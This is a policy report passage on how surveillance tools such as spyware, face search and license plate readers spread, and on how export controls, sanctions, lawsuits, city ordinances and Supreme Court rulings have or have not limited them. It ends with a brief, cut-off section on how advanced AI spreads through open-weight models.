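Some tools reached other users before national agencies. Clearview's early users were investors, then New York's police, then federal agencies. Cellebrite sold machines to phone shops before it sold to police, and Hacking Team's first spyware customer was the Milan police. Flock first sold to neighborhoods, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites a 2024 report that California homeowners' associations were buying its license plate readers and giving police open access to them.

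When tools moved up from towns to national agencies, the agencies usually gained something different from what town police had gained from the Border Patrol's early lead. Federal agents already knew how to read license plates, but they lacked cameras on thousands of ordinary streets, which private customers and towns paid for. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DEA signs agreements with the state, local and tribal forces whose readers feed its network. A tool that moves up can be harder on the people being watched than one that moves down, because the agency receiving the records can arrest and deport people far from the town that voted for the cameras.

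The origin of these tools is best judged by who first put a working product in front of users, and by that test Flock and Clearview both started outside national agencies. Public money did pay for early face recognition research, and Britain's Home Office invented the plate reader. But governments have funded early work on a great deal of modern computing, so counting such work as the origin would make the premise that these tools began with governments almost impossible to disprove.

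A national agency's early use of a capability is good evidence that it exists and that somebody will pay for it, but does not show that town police or criminals will get it soon. Private buyers may also have a capability that national agencies do not use. Smaller users tend to follow when the price falls to a small share of their budget and they can use the tool without hiring anyone. The delay has ranged from about a year for fusion software to decades for face searches, too wide a range to assume a standard delay.

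## Export controls, sanctions and lawsuits against spyware makers

Remote spyware has spread mostly among national governments, and since 2013 some of those governments have tried to limit who can sell it and to whom. They have required export licenses, cut spyware firms off from American suppliers, frozen assets, refused visas and restricted what US agencies may buy. WhatsApp and individual victims have also sued spyware makers. Several firms have suffered badly, but there is little evidence that fewer governments can now hack phones.

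### Export licenses

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their list. The entry covers the systems that create, deliver and control spyware, so a company should need a license before it ships such a system to a foreign police force. The agreement is not legally binding. Each government writes the list into its own law and decides which sales to allow, according to *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), a study of the spyware market for the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

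Security researchers objected that they use similar tools to find software flaws and report them, sometimes to companies abroad. The members added exemptions for that work in 2017, and the United States did not apply the controls until 2022. Israel has never joined, although it accounts for 44 percent of the companies, investors and people on the Atlantic Council's map. Its defense ministry licenses spyware exports under Israeli law and approved NSO's sales. In November 2021, weeks after the United States blacklisted NSO, Israel cut the number of countries allowed to buy such tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Israeli firms probably lost more potential customers through this cut than through any measure aimed at a single company.

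The European Union's 2021 export regulation lets a member state require a license even for surveillance products that are not on any control list, if the buyer might use them for repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a risk must report it. But national authorities grant the licenses, and the regulation does not restrict what EU governments buy. Fourteen of the 27 member states have bought spyware from NSO. A European Parliament inquiry found that Greece had facilitated exports of Intellexa's Predator spyware, which was then abused by Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a militia accused of war crimes. By September 2024, the EU had passed no law in response.

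Export law has worked best where prosecutors have enforced it. Prosecutors in Munich investigated the German firm FinFisher for selling spyware to Turkey without the license that EU rules had required since 2015. The company went out of business in 2022, and the prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023.

### The American trade blacklist

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on its Entity List, the first spyware makers to appear there. Anyone sending American goods, software or technology to a listed company needs a license. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial," according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The department added four companies linked to Intellexa in 2023.

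The list stops Americans from supplying a company but not from investing in it or buying it. In early 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, according to *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), an update of the Atlantic Council's map. NSO announced later that year that American investors had bought it. Graham and colleagues call Candiru's new investor evidence of an enforcement gap, but stricter enforcement of the list would not prevent such deals. The government would need a separate rule on what Americans may fund abroad, or Treasury sanctions, which do forbid these deals.

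NSO wants to get off the list. It has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). David Friedman, who was Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then his ambassador to Israel, became its chairman in late 2025. The company was still on the list in June 2026.

In September 2026 US lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to add Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had called a leading cyberespionage firm, to its Entity List. Appin had persuaded an Indian court to order Reuters to take down its investigation, but Reuters later got the ruling overturned, according to Techdirt's collection of posts titled *entity list*. Hack-for-hire firms sell stolen emails and files instead of software. They serve private clients, such as people fighting lawsuits, who could never buy Pegasus,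 and the rules on exporting spyware systems do little to restrict them.

### The executive order and the Paragon contract

Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, restricts federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. It forbids "operational use" of spyware that poses significant security risks to the US government, or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or person, as quoted in a letter from three House Democrats (Lee, Brown and Ansari, 2025). An agency can use a product if it certifies that the product does not pose these risks. The order does not bind state or local police.

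In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon without competitive bidding. ICE did not specify the product, but Paragon is best known for Graphite, which can break into a phone without the owner clicking on anything. In October the Biden administration stopped work on the contract to check whether it complied with the president's 2023 executive order restricting government use of commercial spyware. The Trump administration let work resume in August 2025. By then AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, had bought Paragon and merged it with another company it controlled, REDLattice.

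Quintin, a technologist at EFF, called the arrangement an "end run" around the executive order. American ownership might answer the concern about foreign control, but it does not stop customers from abusing Graphite, or stop Paragon's own staff from spying on US officials. In early 2025, WhatsApp found about 90 users in various countries who had been targeted with Graphite, and researchers confirmed that journalists and activists in Italy were among the victims. Paragon said it ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies because they declined its help in determining whether the tool had been used against a journalist.

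ICE closed the contract on January 20, 2026. The Department of Homeland Security said ICE has no relationship with Paragon or its buyer, but would not say whether agents could still get Paragon's tools through a third party, according to KETR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). On April 1, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress that he had approved a spyware tool, which he did not name, for use against foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers. He had certified that the tool complied with the order, according to CyberScoop. In its reply, ICE (2026) also promised legal authorization, safeguards and oversight for the tool, but it is unclear whether agents get a warrant before using it.

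Congress has been unable to check. In July, Gary Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, complained that ICE and its parent department had given his staff none of the information they requested in December and January. He asked for the reports that the order requires agencies to send to the president's national security adviser. Those reports stay inside the executive branch, so Congress sees them only if the administration agrees.

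The order was still in force in 2026, and ICE relied on it to justify its purchase from Paragon. The order delayed that contract by about ten months, but its larger effect may have been on companies that want to sell to American agencies. NSO wrote in a court filing that it was "reasonably foreseeable" that an American agency would use Pegasus. The prospect of such a sale gives a company a reason to drop abusive customers, but that reason weakens if the US government will buy from firms whose customers have spied on journalists.

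### Sanctions and visa bans

Treasury sanctions are harsher than the trade blacklist. They freeze a target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target, and many foreign banks then refuse to as well. In March 2024 the department sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies, the first time it had used this power against people in the spyware business. It added more names that September.

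In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people, including Hamou, from its sanctions list, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Two months later a Greek court convicted Hamou over Predator. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told NPR that American policy was starting to erode after a high point under Biden.

The State Department can also refuse visas to people who develop, sell or misuse commercial spyware, and to their immediate families. It announced this policy in February 2024 and had applied it to 13 people by April. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a ban made anyone quit. The policy may still deter engineers who have no assets to freeze but want to visit or work in the United States.

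In February 2026 the Treasury used a law against the theft of American trade secrets to sanction Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought stolen exploits from Peter Williams of Trenchant. The broker says it sells only to Russian customers, so losing access to American banks may not hurt it much. The sanctions serve more as a warning to Western researchers, because an American who sells the broker an exploit now breaks sanctions law even if the seller developed it.

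### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on principles for the sale and use of hacking tools. It includes governments, companies and campaign groups, and in 2025 it produced a code of practice for governments. The code is voluntary, and no body can punish a government that breaks it. Israel and India, both major centers of the industry, did not sign the 2024 declaration. In an earlier American-led statement, from March 2023, governments promised to work against the misuse of commercial spyware, and Poland later joined them. That statement is also voluntary and unenforceable.

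These agreements could still help by giving officials a shared standard for refusing export licenses. Roberts and colleagues prefer regulating the market to banning spyware altogether. They argue that a complete ban would lead governments to press harder for built-in access to everyone's encrypted messages.

### WhatsApp against NSO

In 2019 attackers used NSO's Pegasus spyware against about 1,400 WhatsApp users, sending the attack through WhatsApp's own servers. WhatsApp sued NSO in California, where it could show direct harm to its system. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October Hamilton ruled that the punitive award was excessive and cut it to $4 million, nine times the compensation (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4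 Million*). NSO's chief executive had testified that the company spent $59 million on research and development in 2024, so the final $4.4 million was less than a month of that budget.

Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. The ban matters more than the damages because a spyware maker needs a way to reach its targets' phones, and billions of people use WhatsApp. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. Its appeal was still pending in May 2026.

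The order has been hard to enforce. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reports that in June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new messages that tried to trick users into clicking malicious links. A Meta investigator said that 23 new accounts showed technical signs the company associates with NSO. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. On October 16 Hamilton refused the request, writing that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern about disclosure.

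Individual victims have done worse in American courts. In September 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a case against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Salvadoran news organization whose staff had been victims of Pegasus. An appeals court had revived the case after an earlier dismissal, and the journalists plan to appeal again, according to *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*, a statement by their lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute.

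### The Greek convictions

Greece's scandal began in 2022, when a financial journalist and the leader of a center-left party said that the state had spied on them with Predator. The head of the intelligence service lost his job. The government has always denied buying Predator, and in 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence that state agencies had used it.

In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, Hamou and two other businesspeople linked to Intellexa of breaching the secrecy of communications. It suspended their sentences while they appeal. No official stood trial with them. In Poland, prosecutors have charged officials, but the company that supplied Pegasus has not faced trial there.

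The Greek verdict did not settle who ordered the spying. In July Dilian claimed in a court filing that he had lawfully sold Predator to Greek state authorities, and two opposition parties, PASOK and SYRIZA, asked prosecutors to act, according to Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026). Dilian has an interest in sharing the blame, so his claim needs documents to support it. The same month, eight victims sued Intellexa and people they link to it for €1 million each, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

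### What became of the firms

| Firm | Main action against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team, Italy | A hacker published its files in 2015; Italy withdrew its general export license in 2016 | Changed owners in 2019 and became Memento Labs, which still makes spyware |
| FinFisher, Germany | Criminal investigation into unlicensed exports | Closed in 2022 |
| QuaDream, Israel | No US sanctions; researchers exposed its spyware in April 2023 | Closed soon afterwards, according to Israeli press reports |
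| NSO, Israel | US blacklist in 2021; WhatsApp's lawsuit | Lost staff and money; announced American buyers in 2025 |
| Candiru, Israel | US blacklist in 2021 | Still operating; new American investor in 2025 |
| Intellexa, Greece and elsewhere | US blacklist in 2023; sanctions in 2024 | Activity fell, then recovered; founder convicted in 2026 |
| Paragon, Israel | US contract on hold from 2024 to 2025 | American owners since late 2024 |

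NSO provides the best evidence that controls can hurt a company. Within weeks of the blacklisting, the credit rating agency Moody's warned of a growing risk that NSO would default on about $500 million of debt. L3Harris discussed buying NSO's technology in 2022 but gave up after the White House objected. NSO had about 700 employees that year and fewer than 400 by 2025. Its chief executive testified that the company lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. NSO reported 60 customers in 40 countries in 2021 and about 55 in 31 countries by 2024.

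NSO lost nearly a quarter of its countries but less than a tenth of its customers. The blacklist was one of several causes. Journalists had published a list of possible Pegasus targets four months earlier, Israel cut its own export list in the same month as the blacklisting, and NSO chose to concentrate on NATO countries. The figures are still consistent with NSO keeping its better-regulated buyers and losing others, which was roughly what the US government wanted.

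Intellexa's decline was shorter. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking infrastructure, saw less Predator activity after the 2024 sanctions and a series of public reports, but found new servers within months. In December 2025 Google reported that Intellexa was still obtaining zero-day exploits. QuaDream closed without facing American sanctions, which suggests that exposure by researchers can damage a small firm as much as government action can.

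### Whether the market shrank

A failing company's customers may buy from a rival, so the state of the whole market matters more than NSO's finances. The Atlantic Council's first map of the market, which used records from 1992 to 2023, listed 435 entities in 42 countries, and the 2025 update lists 561 in 46. Graham and colleagues conclude that the market is growing.

Their figures support a narrower claim. Of the 130 entities they added, only four were spyware vendors, while 55 were individuals and 34 were investors. Only 43 of the 130 were new in 2024. The rest already existed but had escaped notice, including ten resellers that helped sell Pegasus to Mexican government buyers. The update also counted a company as active in 2024 if there was no evidence of either activity or closure, so the map is good for finding connections but cannot be used to measure how many firms gave up.

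The evidence on investors is stronger. The number of American investors on the map rose from 11 to 31 in a single year, although the US government had blacklisted and sanctioned people in the industry and denied them visas. Investors seem to have expected the business to survive, and AE Industrial Partners may have expected American ownership to make Paragon easier to sell to US agencies.

Britain's cyber security agency estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial spyware over the previous decade. In April 2026 it estimated that about 100 had access to spyware or other intrusion tools. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that more governments can hack phones, because the second estimate covers more kinds of tool, and a count of every country that has ever bought spyware doesn't fall when some stop using it. But the estimates provide no evidence that controls have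 reduced the number of governments able to hack phones.

### Moving the business or slowing it

Critics say that controls mostly move the trade elsewhere. Skilled people can leave a blacklisted company and start another, and the founders on the first map had each been involved in 2.2 companies on average. Firms also change their names and the countries where they are registered. According to press reports, some Israeli exploit developers moved to Barcelona after Israel tightened its export rules, where they could work under Spanish rules. Resellers can hide the maker's identity from the buyer, and so far neither American policy nor the international talks have dealt with resellers.

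Some of this movement is unrelated to controls. Former NSO employees founded Interionet in 2015 and QuaDream in 2016, at least five years before the blacklist. Candiru had changed its name four times by 2020, when it became Saito Tech. A map of new firms and names is therefore not enough to distinguish displacement from the usual practices of a secretive industry.

Supporters can reply that controls succeed if they make spyware slower to get and more expensive. This argument is stronger for spyware than for plate readers, because exploits stop working once the flaws they use are patched. If a spyware firm loses its suppliers or cannot pay its staff for a year, its customers can be left with a tool that no longer works. If controls keep the price in the millions, they protect people from local police and private buyers, who cannot pay that much, even if every rich government can.

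The available prices do not show that controls had this effect. Testimony in the WhatsApp case put NSO's standard European price between 2018 and 2020 at $7 million for 15 phones at a time. That is about $467,000 per phone, four times what NSO charged in 2016, and the rise came before the blacklist. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone, up from a highest offer of $3 million in 2019. Apple and Google made phones much harder to hack in those years, which would have raised prices even without sanctions. High prices for new exploits also do not keep old ones from criminals, as happened when Coruna spread to thieves.

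To settle much of the argument, researchers would need yearly counts of each firm's active customers, including firms that no government has blacklisted. If NSO's lost customers were hacking phones with another company's product within a year or two, the blacklist mostly moved business to NSO's competitors. If many of them had no working spyware for several years, it delayed their hacking. Contract prices would also help if researchers compared them with what Apple and Google pay for reports of similar flaws, since both should rise as phones get harder to hack.

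Governments could publish the export licenses they grant, as Roberts and colleagues recommend, with the product and the destination. Apple and WhatsApp know how many users they warn about spyware each year in each country, and publishing those totals would reveal far less about their detection methods than the evidence Hamilton wanted in the contempt case.

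## Court settlements, local votes and limits on police use

Export controls and sanctions act mostly on spyware's sellers. Inside the United States, state courts, city councils and the Supreme Court have tried to limit who can use face searches, plate readers and phone location data, and how they can use them. These limits can reduce the number of buyers, reduce use by the remaining buyers, or improve records of misuse, but one effect does not guarantee the others. For example, a city can drop a supplier and keep the capability, and a police force can log every search without running fewer searches.

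### The Clearview settlement

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to notify people and get their written consent before collecting their fingerprints, iris scans or faceprints (the templates that face search software makes from photos). People can sue a company themselves, without waiting for a regulator, and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*.

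The ACLU sued Clearview AI under this law in May 2020, together with groups that represent domestic violence survivors, undocumented immigrants and sex workers. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its work as speech. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the court disagreed, ruling that the law restricted the company no more than Illinois needed to protect its residents' privacy. The two sides then settled, and Clearview admitted no wrongdoing.

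The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022), which a judge signed on May 11, 2022, permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals access to its face database, free or paid, anywhere in the country. The ban does not cover customers that the Illinois law exempts, such as some banks, or uses that meet the law's consent rules. It would also lapse if a new law allowed the sales. For five years, Clearview may not serve any state or local agency in Illinois, or any private company there, even an exempt one. The order does not restrict access for federal agencies or for police in other states.

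The settlement limited Clearview's customers but did not permanently reduce its collection of faceprints. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* required Clearview to delete the faceprints it had made while serving private customers, but allowed it to make them again as a government contractor, because the Illinois law exempts government contractors. Clearview had about 10 billion faceprints at the time, and the collection has kept growing.

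No breach of the order is widely known, but outsiders have little chance of finding one because the agreement requires no audit or published customer list. Only the parties can ask the court to enforce it. The ACLU of Illinois says Clearview must stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge, but the order's wording is weaker. It bars access for government employees who are "not acting in their official capacity," so an officer who signs up alone to work on a real case could argue that the ban doesn't apply to him.

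Other companies served some of the buyers that Clearview had to turn away. Anyone can still search for a stranger's face on PimEyes, though the results are weaker. Shops can buy systems that compare customers with their own watchlist and do not need billions of photos from the web. Clearview itself soon offered companies its matching software without the photos, which the order allows. A bank can use this software to check a customer against its own records, but not to identify a stranger. The order therefore kept the most powerful face search away from most private users. There are no public figures on how many of Clearview's former private customers bought something else.

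The five-year bar on selling Clearview's service to Illinois police ends in May 2027. The company will then no longer have to filter out photos taken in Illinois, although residents can still ask it to block their own faces. The groups that sued have promised not to sue again over the same practices. They can ask the court to release them from that promise only if a new law restricts sales to Illinois agencies, so any further protection depends on the state legislature.

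In 2025, people whose photos Clearview had collected settled a separate federal case against the company. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it gave them a claim worth 23 percent of its value, and they will get more money if the company prospers.

### Laws that require a council vote

Seattle replaced its little-used 2013 ordinance on surveillance equipment with a stricter one in 2017. The ACLU has promoted a model law on police surveillance since 2016, and around 20 cities and counties have adopted some version of it. Before police buy, borrow or accept a surveillance tool, they must usually publish what it does, what it costs and how it affects privacy, and propose rules for its use. Residents can comment, the council votes, and the police report on the tool every year. Laws that cover borrowing and gifts also apply, at least on paper, to the grants, free trials and donations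 that had let police avoid a vote.

*Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, is the best-known study of these laws. It examines Seattle's 2017 ordinance and compares it with rules in five other cities. In some notable cases, city staff did not recognize that the tools they were describing relied on algorithms, so a council reading their descriptions would not know to ask about error rates. The study covered paperwork rather than purchases, so it cannot show whether the law led Seattle to buy less surveillance technology. Comparing Seattle with cities that lack such laws would be difficult too, because councils that pass them are probably warier of surveillance to begin with.

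City councils often approve police requests to use surveillance technology. In 2022 San Francisco's council voted 7-4 to let police watch private security cameras live for up to 24 hours at a time, two years after officers had done so during protests without its approval. In 2023 San Diego's council approved streetlight cameras with plate readers, although its own privacy board had recommended against them. San Francisco voters weakened the city's law in 2024 by letting police try a new tool for up to a year before asking for approval. The clearest effect of these laws is that residents can find out what tools police have and what rules apply to them. The evidence that the laws reduce the number of buyers is much weaker.

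Councils can also drop a tool without a special law by declining to renew its contract. Officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that their plate readers worked and received none, according to EFF, and they ended the programs.

### City bans on facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. More than a dozen others followed, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. The ban in Portland, Oregon, is one of the few that also stop private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

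The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run face searches for them despite their cities' bans. San Francisco's police had made at least five such requests since the ban, none of which produced a match, and the department admitted that the requests broke city law. Austin's police had received results from at least 13 searches. These counts include only the requests that reporters could trace. The bans probably still reduced use a great deal, since New York's police, in a city about eight times Austin's size, handled nearly 10,000 requests for face searches in 2019 alone.

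The gap in local limits was larger in New Orleans. The city banned facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again in 2022 for investigating violent crime. In 2025 the Post reported that for two years officers had been getting live alerts from a nonprofit's private camera network, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. As with the neighboring forces, the police received results from a system they did not run.

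### Limits on plate-reader data

By 2020 at least 16 states had laws on plate readers or their data, according to the Brennan Center. The most important limit is how long police can keep a record of a car not connected to a crime. New Hampshire allows three minutes, according to the ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock and Other Mass Surveillance License Plate Readers* (2026). Before this year's backlash, Maine allowed 21 days, Minnesota 60 days and Georgia 30 months. Many states set no limit, which leaves the choice to each department or its supplier.

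A short limit on how long police can keep license plate records reduces misuse even when nobody is monitoring the officers. New Hampshire's three-minute limit gives police enough time to compare a plate with a hot list but leaves almost nothing to search afterwards. Under that limit, the Florida officer who looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times would have learned very little. However, police could not have traced the Brown University gunman from stored records.

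Flock used to delete records after 30 days by default. In August 2026 it began recommending seven days, with an "Evidence Mode" that lets detectives keep particular records for longer. Gioino reports that, according to the company, over 90 percent of the searches officers ran without a full plate took place within a week, so the shorter limit may not hinder police much. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, notes that the recommendation is not binding. Each city's contract sets the limit, and even a short one does not remove copies that another agency has already taken.

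Contracts can also undermine a city's own limits. Austin's council required police to delete license plate data within seven days and mostly banned sharing it. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* warned that vague wording in the city's contract with Flock might let the company keep some of the data longer and share it with outside police. Austin has since stopped using Flock.

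Bans on sharing data have failed repeatedly, often because of a setting. Police in Lynnwood, Washington, turned on 25 cameras in June 2025 and soon learned that a nationwide search feature gave outsiders more access than the city had approved. They had the feature switched off within ten days. Nearby Redmond turned off all its cameras after the Border Patrol gained improper access to another town's system, according to Techdirt. Syracuse, New York, shared its data nationwide by mistake, and outside agencies searched it 4.4 million times in a year. The city cancelled its contract when this became public. San Francisco police illegally shared data with forces in other states, according to KQED.

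Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock in August 2025 and ordered the company to shut down all 19 cameras. Flock removed the fixed cameras but then reinstalled them without permission, and the city had to send a formal demand that it remove them again.

### Logs and audits

Most of these breaches became public because the software records searches. In Los Angeles, a police order that followed a state audit requires the department to log the time, user, search terms and purpose of every license plate search and keep the log for at least five years, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses*.

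EFF found in Flock's search logs that more than 80 agencies had given reasons for searches that relied on stereotypes about Romani people. Many of the reasons mentioned no crime. Officers ran those searches across thousands of departments' cameras, and apparently none of the departments objected. Flock also has a filter that checks the reasons officers enter for signs of abortion or immigration searches. Senator Ron Wyden called it meaningless, because an officer can type "investigation" instead.

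Logs don't stop an officer from searching, but Flock has lost customers because of them. Oak Park, Illinois, cancelled eight Flock cameras after an audit found that the system lacked safeguards. Other cities are trying closer supervision first. Palo Alto, California, asked its independent police auditor to review its 30 Flock cameras, according to the Mountain View Voice (2026).

### The Los Angeles audit

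The Los Angeles police had used 138 Flock cameras since July 2023. They let the agreement expire on July 11, 2026 and stopped using the cameras, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*. The department's inspector general had just audited its plate readers.

One agreement in the audit required Flock to retain "all data collected for five years," instead of its usual 30 days, and let the company use the material for any purpose. Another let it train its software on anonymized footage. Flock says its customers own their data, but a contract can give customers ownership and still let the company keep and use a copy. The department has drafted new terms that would forbid suppliers from training AI on the city's data.

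The audit also found that alerts had helped recover 337 stolen cars, but at least 161 alerts were for cars that were not stolen, according to the office of the Los Angeles council member for District 13. The police investigated those 161 owners over two months.

Los Angeles police did not give up plate readers when the agreement expired. The department has readers from other suppliers, and days after the expiry the council office learned that it was negotiating a new contract with Flock. They still had no deal in September. The more lasting change may be a rule that the civilian board overseeing the police approved in July, which requires public comment and a board vote before the department signs any new plate-reader contract.

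### The Flock cancellations of 2026

The San Francisco Standard counted 82 Flock contracts that customers in 28 states ended between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the first five months of 2026. By early September, Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, had counted 214 cities and counties that had left Flock, according to TechSpot. Ninety of them left in August, more than the Standard had found in almost five years.

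Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, told Fortune in August that the company was gaining customers ten times as fast as it was losing them. That ratio is plausible for the first five months of the year, when it would have meant about 390 new customers for a company with cameras in some 6,000 communities. It is hard to believe for August, when it would have meant about 900 in one month. Langley may have been counting homeowners' associations and businesses, whose cancellations no public tracker follows. By September, the number of cities and counties Flock had lost was less than 4 percent of the number of communities it served, but in December it announced it would cut more than a quarter of its staff.

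The opposition came from both parties. Gioino (2026) reports in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate to bipartisan target* that two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their Flock contracts on the same day in August. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Florida's transportation department barred all plate readers from state highways, and several sheriffs there then gave up Flock cameras altogether, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Some councils kept the cameras despite protests. West Hollywood renewed its contract, perhaps partly because the county sheriff polices the city and relies on the cameras.

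These totals include places that left Flock but still use plate readers. Some cities switched to Axon or Motorola, and Stanford University moved to Genetec, according to 48 Hills' *It's not just Flock* (2026). In *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (Diaz, 2026), privacy experts say the rivals are no better, and the ACLU says Axon and Motorola are building similar networks. Switching still has a short-term effect because each departure removes cameras from the nationwide search that all other Flock customers use, but the effect will not last if the departing cities all join the same rival.

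### Phone location in the Supreme Court

Federal judges had long allowed police to get many business records without a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the checks they write or the numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police investigating a series of store robberies had obtained records from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies without a warrant. About 101 times a day, the records placed his phone within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that getting seven days of such records is a search. People carry their phones almost everywhere, so the records show visits to homes, doctors and political offices. Nobody can avoid creating them without giving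 up the phone. Police can also use them to trace anyone's past movements, including those of people they did not suspect at the time. The Court left open whether getting records for a shorter period is also a search.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled that question in *Chatrie* in June 2026. The Google records in the case were more precise, giving a location about every two minutes, accurate to about 20 meters. The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. The Court answered that even one trip, to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, can be private, and that constitutional protection does not depend on police taking a minimum amount of data. It also rejected the idea that people choose to share their movements with the police by using ordinary phone services. Five justices joined the main opinion, a sixth agreed for other reasons, and three dissented.

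Lawyers disagree about what *Chatrie* means for license-plate readers. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told The Record that the Court looked at everything in the database, not just what police took from it, which helps the case against large camera networks. Flock Safety replies that its cameras record cars only at separate points on public roads and cannot see inside private places. The Court gave Flock some support by distinguishing a 1983 case about following a car partly because the car stayed on public roads. But it also said that the 1983 ruling covered only a simple radio beeper. In January, before *Chatrie*, Flock said that more than 30 courts had found that fixed readers do not conduct searches. Many of those cases involved fewer cameras than police can search now.

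A warrant rule also gives defendants limited protection. Carpenter won his case, but his conviction and 116-year sentence stood, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under the rules of the time. In *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, Lopez (2026), a law professor and former Justice Department official, expects the same to happen to Chatrie. Lopez adds that judges usually consider such searches only after the searches have turned up evidence of a crime, which makes it tempting to approve them. Google insisted on warrants before any court required them, and it objected that 3,000 warrants judges had already signed were too broad. Police did not pursue 2,500 of those, which suggests that Google's objections prevented more searches than the judges did.

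### Buying what would need a warrant

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concern records that police forced a company to hand over. Neither case decided whether police need a warrant to buy similar records, and according to Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, no court seems to have ruled directly on that question.

The records come from ordinary phone apps. Data brokers pay developers to include code that reports a phone's location. Brokers also collect locations from the automated auctions for advertising space, which can send a phone's coordinates to many bidders, including those that lose. Other firms combine the data and sell it. One, Venntel, has supplied the border agency and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In 2022 the ACLU published records from a lawsuit that included hundreds of thousands of location points the border agency had bought, a small part of the data available to it.

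Agencies argue that they are buying location data on the open market, as any company could, and compelling no one to hand it over. Critics reply that purchased records reveal the same trips to the doctor as compelled ones. *Chatrie* strengthens the critics' case, because the Court rested its decision mainly on what the records show about a person. Until a court rules on purchases, the main limit on an agency is its budget, and no judge reviews the purchase in advance. This also weakens the warrant rule, since police can sometimes buy from a broker data that they would otherwise need a judge's approval to get.

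Senate Bill 4082, which is bipartisan, would limit police purchases of data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Similar bills have failed in several earlier Congresses. Bowman thinks this one would also require a warrant before police buy the kind of location data that plate readers produce. That may depend on the courts. If police don't need a warrant to search a plate database, the bill might not cover buying access to one.

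## What the pattern predicts for advanced AI

Advanced AI is spreading through counterparts of all five channels that carried surveillance tools to smaller users. The most important so far is rebuilding. Several companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In December 2026, the best of these was about three months behind the best model on public sale. By comparison, license plate readers took roughly ten years to spread from the Border Patrol to one in 45 local agencies. AI also makes the older tools easier to use, because it can do work that used to need an analyst or a skilled hacker.

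### How AI reaches smaller users

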